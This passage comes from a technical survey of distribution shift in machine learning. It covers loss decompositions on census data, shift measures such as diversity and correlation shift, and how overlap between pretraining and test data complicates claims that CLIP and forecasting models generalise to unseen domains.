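Liu and colleagues used the method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, which also divided the loss on satellite images into three parts. The method starts from the fact that we can compare P(y|x) between two datasets only for inputs that occur in both. If nobody in the training data is over 80, we can't tell from it how employment at 85 differs between two states.

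The method therefore makes the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common on both sides. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the training and test data, then

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Nobody has a sample from S, so the method approximates one by reweighting the two samples that exist:

1. Train the model on the training side. Measure its average loss on held-out training-side records and on labelled test-side records.
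2. Pool the inputs from both sides and train a second classifier to tell which side each came from. Its output π(x) is the probability that x came from the test side.
3. Give each held-out training-side record the weight π(x) and each test-side record the weight 1 − π(x). If the samples differ in size, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the test side's share of the pooled records.
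4. Calculate the weighted average loss on each side. Both averages now refer to the same inputs but use different labels.
5. Take the differences between the four averages in turn.

For example, if a kind of person is four times as common on the test side and the samples are equal in size, π(x) is 0.8. Each such training-side record then gets a weight of 0.8 and each such test-side record a weight of 0.2, so the two groups have equal total weight.

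Write R_P(x) for the model's expected loss at x with training-side labels, and R_Q(x) for the loss with test-side labels. The total increase in loss is then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part is large when hard but familiar inputs become more common, the second when the relation changes, and the third when the model does badly on new or rare inputs. Liu and colleagues add the first and third parts to get the effect of changed inputs. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices of S lead to much the same conclusions.

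They tested the method on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person is employed. They created the shift in each experiment themselves, so they knew the answer. The last three columns give each part of the loss in percentage points.

| Training data | Test data | Hard but familiar people | Changed relation | New or rare people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
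| only people up to 25 | all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| too many people up to 25 | all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the changed relation between the inputs and employment accounts for about three quarters of the loss. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs, although it affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they trained a new model on West Virginia data with education included, it reached 70% in Maryland.

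With age groups as domains, the second experiment is a hybrid shift with partial overlap, because the training data has no one over 25, and the third is a subpopulation shift. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73% in the second experiment, and reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80% in the third. But people who were new or rare relative to the training data account for most of the loss in both, so the decomposition doesn't clearly distinguish a missing group from a scarce one. Someone who had only the last row of the table might have paid for new data in the third experiment, where reweighting was enough.

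### What the 169 pairs count

Liu and colleagues report results for 169 pairs of training and test domains. Three settings each pair one training state (California, Mississippi or Nebraska) with 50 test states, which gives 150 pairs. The accident data add 13 pairs, the taxi data add three, and the later years in New York add three.

The paper's main finding is that changes in P(y|x) predominate, but its main text is unclear about the total. It describes all 169 pairs as having lost more than 8 points of accuracy, whereas the appendix shows that 169 is the number of all pairs. Of those that lost more than 8 points, 87.2% owed over half of the drop to a changed relation, and 70.2% owed over 60% to it. (The introduction gives 80% without a precise threshold.)

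The paper does not state how many pairs lost that much, but only totals of 47, 94 or 141 fit both rounded percentages. A changed relation therefore caused most of a large drop in 41, 82 or 123 of the 169 pairs. The pairs are far from independent, since 150 of them come from only three training states. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses the same three census tasks but covers 7,650 pairs, training on each state and testing on every other.

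Liu and colleagues chose seven pairs for closer study, to cover a wide range of shifts.

| Training data → test data | Drop in points | Share from a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
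| Accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income in California, mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the first six rows, the test place or year is absent from training, so all six are domain generalisation. The changed relation accounts for between 13% and 100% of the drop in these rows, so its share can't be inferred from the name of the setting. The last row is an artificial subpopulation shift in which 80% of the training data come from the younger group and 80% of the test data from the older one.

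### Earlier findings that did not carry over

The last column of the table concerns a finding from *Accuracy on the Line* that models' accuracy on shifted data rises nearly linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and compared the two accuracies. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line explains. The line fitted well in the two cases where changed inputs dominated and poorly in most others. The pattern is rough, since the line fits the taxi data better than the accident data even though the changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounts for a larger share in the taxi data. But for the accident data, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon.

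The ranking of methods also changed from pair to pair. Ensembles of decision trees did well in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the training data better. Methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness did about as well as XGBoost, the model they were built on. The results of methods that optimise for the worst case varied widely with their settings. Those that needed the data divided into groups used sex or the hour of the day, and balancing men and women can do little to correct for economic differences between states.

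An extended version of the study suggests that these results were not limited to the original 22 methods. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) tested 45 methods on eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(y|x) were still the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of underlying model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than which possible shifts a worst-case method guarded against.

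Older tabular benchmarks had given little sign of this problem. They often compare demographic groups, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. Liu and colleagues measured the loss as relative regret:

relative regret = (error of the transferred model / error of the best model for the test side) − 1

Relative regret is the transferred model's extra error as a share of the local model's error. If the transferred model is wrong on 30% of cases and the local model on 20%, relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small between the demographic groups in five widely used benchmarks, so the relation learned from one group largely held for the other.

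### California to Puerto Rico

For the income task, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from 20,000 people in California. Its accuracy was 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico. They report a drop of 10.3 points, slightly more than the difference between those two figures, and attribute 89% of it to a change in the relation between the features and income.

The groups that people usually record (white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women) make up nearly the same shares of the population in California and Puerto Rico, with no difference above about three percentage points. Weighting the California records to match Puerto Rico's mix of sex and race would change very little. But 41% of the people in the California data earn at least $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico.

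To find where the relation differed most, Liu and colleagues trained one income model on each side, weighting both towards the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed most about college-educated women over 30 who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled records from that group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones did.

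Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. So Liu and colleagues added a census column on English proficiency, which the standard dataset omits. With that column, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The column made no significant difference in South Dakota.

A rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, if the test sample has the same share of high earners as the full data, so the repair is not as close to complete as it looks. In that case, the original model's relative regret was at least 28.2 / 10.6 − 1 = 166%. The drop of 10.3 points understates the failure because it compares Puerto Rico with California, where incomes are harder to predict. The decomposition has the same limitation because it divides up this drop, not the gap between the original model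 and a good local one.

English proficiency may also help for a simpler reason than the one it was added for. If people with limited English mostly have low incomes in California, the model will predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans, which is usually correct whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

### A hidden group can look like a new relation

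A change in the proportions of known groups can change P(y|x) for a model that doesn't have group membership as an input, as with education in the Maryland experiment. Suppose that in each of two states, among people whose recorded columns are all identical, 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are employed. Graduates make up 20% of these people in the first state and 60% in the second.

If the data have no column for education, a model can learn only the overall share employed, which is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48% in the first state and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64% in the second. A model trained in the first state predicts "not employed" for everyone, which is right for 52% of people there and 36% in the second state. Because the recorded inputs are all the same, the decomposition attributes the whole 16-point drop to a change in the relation between inputs and employment, although each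 education group has the same employment rate in both states.

With a column for education, the model predicts "employed" for graduates and "not employed" for everyone else. It is right for 80% of graduates and 60% of the others, so its accuracy is 64% in the first state and 72% in the second. Only the inputs now differ between the states. Whether the same event counts as a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and employment depends on which columns were recorded.

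Worst-case training can still be used if the training data have group labels, even if the model never receives them as an input. Predicting "employed" for everyone is right for 80% of graduates and 40% of the others, so accuracy can't fall below 40%, whatever the mix of the two groups. Predicting "not employed" is right for only 20% of graduates. If the model must give everyone the same answer, Group DRO would therefore train it to predict "employed", which would score 64% in the second state but lose four points in the first.

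A relation can change without a hidden group behind it. If employers in the second state hired fewer people of every kind, no change in the proportion of graduates would explain the drop, and the bound would not hold. The decomposition gives a large middle part in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can record the suspected group and check whether that part shrinks, as it did with education in Maryland.

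### Why ordinary training holds up

*When Shift Happens* (2025) argues that hidden variables of this kind may also explain why ERM keeps matching methods designed for distribution shift. It calls them hidden confounders when they influence both the inputs and the outcome, and its experiments suggest that they are common in real tabular benchmarks. Models that learned domain-specific relations tended to be more accurate both with and without a shift, and adding informative columns that don't cause the outcome improved generalisation.

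Extending the employment example makes this plausible. Suppose the table still lacks education but records whether each person's spouse has a degree, which is true for 90% of graduates and 10% of the others. The spouse's degree doesn't itself affect employment, and its relation to employment differs between the states. Among people with a graduate spouse, 68% are employed in the first state and 77% in the second. A strict search for invariant features would therefore exclude this column.

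An ordinary model trained in the first state would use the column, predicting "employed" for people with a graduate spouse and "not employed" for the rest. Its accuracy would be 61% in the first state and 68% in the second, compared with 52% and 36% without the column. Only education has a stable relation to employment, and nobody recorded it, so a method that uses only stable features would have none available.

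The correlation between learning domain-specific relations and accuracy doesn't alone show that one causes the other, because better models may learn more of these relations and be more accurate for unrelated reasons. *When Shift Happens* counts a model as generalising only if it does well on both familiar and shifted data. That standard favours ERM over a method that gives up some accuracy on familiar data for protection against a severe shift.

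If missing variables are the problem, information about a place might partly replace them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses a language model to turn each row of a table into numerical features. The model's input text can include facts about the domain as well as the row's values.

### Measuring diversity and correlation

Ye, Li and colleagues give formulas in *OoD-Bench* for the two kinds of shift they distinguish, diversity shift and correlation shift. If z is a feature and p and q are its distributions on the two sides, then

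D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found on one side only

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over shared features

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. Suppose half the photographs in both the training and test data show grass and half show sand. In training, 90% of the animals on grass are cows and 90% of those on sand are camels. In the test data, the two animals are swapped. Each background contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the sum, so the correlation shift is ½ × 1.6 = 0.8. There is no diversity shift. If 30% of the test photographs instead showed snow, which never appears in training, the snow would add ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 to the diversity shift.

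Ye and colleagues estimate diversity shift and correlation shift by training a network to tell which side an image and its label came from. They then estimate how common the network's features are on each side. Features with almost no density on one side count towards diversity shift, and the rest can count towards correlation shift.

| Dataset | Test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
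| Terra Incognita | new camera traps | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | a new hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| PACS | a new style, such as sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | known groups, new proportions | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | known groups, new proportions | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a newly collected test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The Camelyon17 value exceeds the theoretical maximum and has a standard error of 0.80, so the figure is of little use. Otherwise the first five rows fit the settings well. Datasets with unseen domains show diversity shift, and those with known groups in new proportions show correlation shift. In one of the NICO training sets, for instance, 10 animals are on snow and 400 in forests, while the test set has 90 on snow and 10 in forests. Vehicles follow the opposite pattern. Every combination of object and background occurs in both the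 training and test sets.

An unseen source can have almost no diversity shift. ImageNet-V2 was collected separately from the original ImageNet, so it can count as an unseen source, but it imitates the original so closely that people can hardly tell the images apart. A new hospital whose stains resemble those in the training data would be a similar case.

Diversity and correlation shift miss some subpopulation shifts because their formulas leave out changes in how common a shared feature is when its relation to the label stays the same. In the income data with mostly younger or mostly older Californians, both age groups appear in both the training and test data, and the decomposition found no change in the relation between inputs and income. Both measures should therefore be zero, although accuracy fell by 11.2 points.

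Ye and colleagues also balance the classes on each side, which removes label shift before they measure anything. They assume that the true causes of the label are observable and affect it in the same way everywhere. Census records that omit education or English proficiency can violate that assumption.

The measures are meant to help people choose an algorithm, but the evidence that they do is modest. Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted a point where it trailed by more than that. On PACS the standard error rounded to 0.0, so CORAL gained a point for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. Group DRO tied for the highest score on correlation shift solely because of Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits, where it reached 32.5% accuracy and ERM 29.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.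 On CelebA and NICO, no method beat ERM by a large margin.

### TableShift and the number of training domains

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses "domain generalisation" in another sense. Its benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. A task counts as domain generalisation if its training data contain at least two domains, because methods such as CORAL and IRM work by comparing training domains. The WILDS definition depends on the test domains instead.

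WILDS and TableShift can classify the same shift differently. One TableShift task predicts whether people with low incomes have public health insurance, and its shift concerns disability status. If a model trains only on people without a disability and is then tested on people with one, WILDS would call this domain generalisation because the test domain is unseen. TableShift would not, because there is only one training domain. TableShift's label helps in deciding which methods can run on a task, but it doesn't indicate whether the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome, or both have changed.

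TableShift includes only tasks on which well-tuned standard models show a statistically significant performance gap between domains. Like Wild-Time, it is therefore a poor guide to how often a change of domain lowers performance.

### The data each diagnostic needs

Naming the setting requires the least information, and finding out where the relation changed requires the most.

| Diagnostic | Labels from the test side | Overlap of inputs | Domain information |
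|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the setting | no | no | the domains on each side |
| Decomposition by Cai and colleagues | enough to score a model | yes | which side each record is from |
| Search for differing groups by Liu and colleagues | enough to train a model | yes | which side each record is from |
| Diversity and correlation shift by Ye and colleagues | yes | only for correlation shift | which side each record is from |

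The decomposition applies to the difference in average loss between two distributions, so it can't directly explain a worst-group score or macro F1, the main scores for several of the earlier datasets. When a split leaves whole combinations of conditions empty, as in the weather data, the two distributions may also overlap too little for a useful comparison.

Without test labels, one can still train the classifier that distinguishes training data from test data and look for unfamiliar inputs. That would give no direct information about a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which accounted for 89% of the performance drop in Puerto Rico. Even a small labelled sample from the new place can also be used to choose a model's settings, which Liu and colleagues found substantially improved both tree ensembles and worst-case methods.

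## Models trained on web data: when no domain is surely unseen

For a model pretrained on web data, checking the benchmark's own training data is no longer enough to tell whether a test domain was unseen, as it usually was in the cases so far. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes CLIP on photographs, paintings and clip art, then tests it on sketches. Sketches have zero weight in the fine-tuning data, so by the benchmark's split this is domain generalisation. But CLIP's pretraining data probably included many sketches, with captions such as "a sketch of a dog" that work much like labels. A domain is unseen only if its weight is zero in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the benchmark's split covers only fine-tuning.

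Overlap between pretraining and test data is common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leaked test images in pretraining data for every benchmark it analysed, and notes that the text used to train language models often includes parts of benchmarks or whole benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three datasets that had been used to pretrain some of the forecasting models. Searching can find copies like these, but it is harder to find out whether a model has seen other data from the same domain.

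### Removing the closest matches

CLIP converts images and captions into features in a shared space. It can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest caption. This method scores well on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Researchers had often taken these scores as evidence that CLIP generalises to new domains.

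In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches in the training data explain CLIP's scores. They took LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using the cosine similarity of CLIP features, and removed every web image that was closer to the test image. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained CLIP from scratch on each reduced set.

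| Removed from the training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches by only 5.4 points. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would be expected to reach about 14% on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

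However, this experiment did not make sketches an unseen domain. For a test sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects, as they acknowledged. Removing every sketch would have required a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of a sketch, and it isn't obvious whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count.

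### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built such a classifier. They grouped sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images together as "renditions" and proceeded as follows:

1. Label 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that keep their fine texture count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions.
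2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of these images, and set the cut-offs so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class really belong to it.
3. Apply them to the 200 million web images. This gives LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Leave out everything else.
4. Clean the test sets in the same way.

At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, or 13.9% with looser cut-offs. The training set from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 6.4% renditions after all close matches were removed.

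The benchmarks' own domain labels were also inexact. DomainNet, for example, has one domain of photographs and five of other styles, but of 1,000 images from the photograph domain that were checked by hand, 111 were renditions. A model fine-tuned on that domain and tested on sketches has therefore already seen some drawings, even within the benchmark's own split.

The next table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each. The scores are averages over the cleaned test sets.

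| Training images | Renditions among them | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | about 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million replaced | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, 16 million replaced | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

This applies a mixed-to-test comparison to pretraining. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The renditions don't seem inherently harder, since the model trained on random web images did slightly better on them than on natural images.

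The loss in accuracy was also about the same at every scale tested, from 4 to 57 million images. On most tests of renditions, training on natural images alone gave about 40% of the accuracy that training on random web images gave. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger datasets and other domains, though they tested only the boundary between natural images and renditions. They conclude that CLIP generalises slightly from natural images to renditions, but much less than people had assumed.

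Even LAION-Natural probably contains some renditions. If 2% of its images are misclassified, about a million are not natural, although many of those may be ambiguous rather than clear drawings. The 17.8% may therefore be slightly higher than it would be if renditions were completely absent.

The experiments also varied the proportions of the two domains while keeping the total number of images fixed. The paper gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in one place and between 1:1 and 3:1 in another, so it doesn't establish a reliable ratio. It shows more clearly that models that start with more natural images need far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A domain's weight alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model learns it, because the other domains contribute too.

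### When part of a domain is missing

Pretraining data can include anywhere from none to all of a style's classes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of mostly natural images and the DomainNet styles. They kept the training sets comparable in size and tested every model on the same classes of sketches.

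| Training data | No sketches | Sketches of some other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| Natural images and other styles | 30.1% | 28.1% |

Adding the other styles raised accuracy by about 10 points, but adding sketches of other classes slightly lowered it. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, expecting any sketch to show one of the classes it had seen sketched in training. They tested this by training on sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, so the shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and 36.9% with them. It reached 44.3% when training also included sketches of the tested classes.

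If each style is a domain, adding any sketches to the training data turns domain generalisation into subpopulation shift. Yet accuracy was 2.0 points lower after one such change and 6.8 points higher after another. The mixture model doesn't fit well because the sketches in training show different classes from those in the test. If each combination of style and class is a domain, the tested combinations remain unseen until the final version. Knowing that a web collection contains sketches is therefore not enough to establish that it contains the relevant part of the domain.

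Some styles remained difficult. Models trained on many other styles did not generalise successfully to Quickdraw, a DomainNet style on which even the original CLIP scores only about 12%.

### Is subpopulation shift enough?

Zhai argues in *Contextures* that studying subpopulation shift is enough for foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. He distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation by the possible inputs instead of domain labels. Under subpopulation shift, every input that can occur in testing could also have occurred in training, while under domain generalisation some could not. This definition avoids the problem of a new hospital whose data has a familiar distribution, but it is hard to apply because a finite collection of images doesn't show exactly which other images could have been in it.

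Zhai argues that pretraining sets are so large that they very likely contain the test samples, and that people usually fine-tune a model on a new distribution before they use it. He does not test either claim.

For common kinds of web image, the large share of renditions in LAION supports the first reason. But a domain's weight in the training data may be positive and still far too small to help. If a domain makes up a share q of the training data, a test on that domain alone gives each of its examples 1/q times its training weight. For renditions, at 7.9%, the factor is about 13. For a kind of image that appears 40 times in 400 million, it is 10 million. Worst-case training can in principle protect against every shift up to a given factor, but for a factor of 10 million this means minimising the loss on the worst 40 images. Many of those would probably have wrong captions, and Zhai names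 sensitivity to outliers as one reason these methods fail. Group DRO can't be used instead, because web images come without group labels.

Fine-tuning, the second reason, removes the shift instead of changing its type. Once a hospital has fine-tuned a model on a good sample of its own slides, its next slides come from the training distribution. Before that, the hospital may still be an unseen domain, and many users have no labelled data for fine-tuning.

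Some domains are also new despite the size of the web:

- **New instruments.** A scanner or satellite sensor that came into use after pretraining has zero weight with certainty. Its images may still resemble older ones, as those from the new satellite in the land-use data seem to have done.
- **Private data.** A hospital's unpublished slides or a bank's loan records should not be in a web collection, but public data may be similar. For specialised models such as those for pathology, one would also have to check which hospitals supplied the pretraining data.
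- **Later events.** Data recorded after a model's release can't have been in its training set. They can also bring concept shift, as when a country elects a new president, but Zhai's analysis assumes only covariate shift.

In all three cases, we can be sure that the data are new, but not that they come from a new distribution. The claim that subpopulation shift suffices is therefore reasonable for common web images, but too strong as a general rule.

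### A new date can belong to a familiar domain

Later data are the easiest of these cases to test. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tests 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on data from 2026, which were collected after those six were released. The table compares the best pretrained model's error with that of the best classical statistical method.

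| Series | Error of the best pretrained model |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 28.4% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 25.8% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 16.9% lower |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% lower |
| Electricity, hourly | 10.6% higher |
| Exchange rates, daily | no significant difference |

The largest gains came on Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the models. That data ends in late 2023, so TimesFM was pretrained on earlier page views but on none of the test data. Neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the irregularity of the series explained where pretraining helped.

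Wikipedia traffic might suit every pretrained model, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also compared the pretrained models with each other. They ranked the six models on each series and found that the TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places higher than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places higher elsewhere. They call the effect modest and describe it as an association, not a demonstrated mechanism.

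On the weekly page views, the newest Chronos model had 26% less error than the best classical method. Familiarity with Wikipedia traffic can therefore explain only a small part of TimesFM's gain, unless Chronos had seen such traffic too. The study doesn't establish how much of it the Chronos models had seen, because several developers describe their training data only in summary. The statistical evidence may also be weaker than it looks, since the daily, weekly and monthly series may come from the same pages.

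Still, the study shows why a later test date doesn't establish that a domain is unseen. A later date rules out memorised test data, but January's page views may behave much like those of earlier years. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore propose that benchmarks hold out whole domains, chosen using what developers disclose about their pretraining data.

### Ways to test pretrained models

When the pretraining data can't be inspected or changed, researchers have tried to use the model itself to infer what it has already learned. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* for DomainBed, a widely used collection of domain generalisation datasets. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for each test image and its features for a caption naming the correct class. This "alignment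 score" predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than did the image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M. Accuracy was almost zero for some low scores and nearly perfect for high ones.

They then used this score to split the test images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" sets. All the methods they tested did poorly on the out-of-pretraining set, where a recent leading method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. On the in-pretraining set, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain.

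The score does not fully support the names of the two sets. CLIP classifies an image by its similarity to captions, so a low score for the correct caption mostly picks out images that CLIP already gets wrong. Such an image may have been in the pretraining data with an unhelpful caption, or it may be mislabelled in the benchmark. The split is useful for testing whether fine-tuning adds anything to what CLIP learned in pretraining, but not for deciding whether a domain was unseen.

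Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, made two other proposals. The first is to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 datasets, each scored by how far its images and class names are from ImageNet's. The scores correlated at −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning. But they only measure distance from the fine-tuning data, so a dataset with a high score can still be common on the web.

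The second is to make CLIP forget a domain. Son and colleagues trained it so that a small classifier could no longer distinguish its features for DomainNet images from those for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 other captioned images to preserve its general ability. The middle column below shows a control model trained only on the captioned images.

| Test images | Original CLIP | General training only | With unlearning |
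|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, unlearning lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on sketches, 7.4 on photographs and 4.2 on the other datasets. It therefore damaged some general ability, yet the model kept much of its skill with sketches, where accuracy fell by about a fifth. Leaving renditions out of pretraining had cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The models and tests differ, but unlearning seems to be a weak substitute for filtering.

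Son and colleagues also offer a fine-tuning method that performed better than other methods after unlearning. It uses 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, such as pixel art. The generator had learned from a large collection of images, so its output may reintroduce some styles the model was supposed to have forgotten.

Researchers who pretrain their own models can control the overlap between pretraining and test data. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark for models of networks such as citation graphs, keeps some datasets entirely out of pretraining. In one setting, the model is pretrained on a broad range of topics, so a held-out dataset may still come from a topic it has seen. In another, the model is pretrained on a single topic and tested on others, which is closer to domain generalisation. The computation required limits this approach. Even the CLIP models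 trained on tens of millions of images took several days on four or eight high-end processors, and commercial models are far larger.

When others have pretrained a model, the remaining option is to disclose its possible exposure to the test data. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of radio channels, keeps its own examples out of pretraining and requires a "data-exposure statement" with each result. The statement lists the data used to develop the model and notes possible overlap, for instance in maps or measurement sites. One of the benchmark's own splits tests a new vehicle link in a simulated town that was also used for training, and *CFM-Bench* describes this as generalisation to a new unit, not to an unseen scene. Developers can only disclose what they know about their data, and for web images even the share of drawings was unknown until researchers had labelled thousands of images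 by hand.
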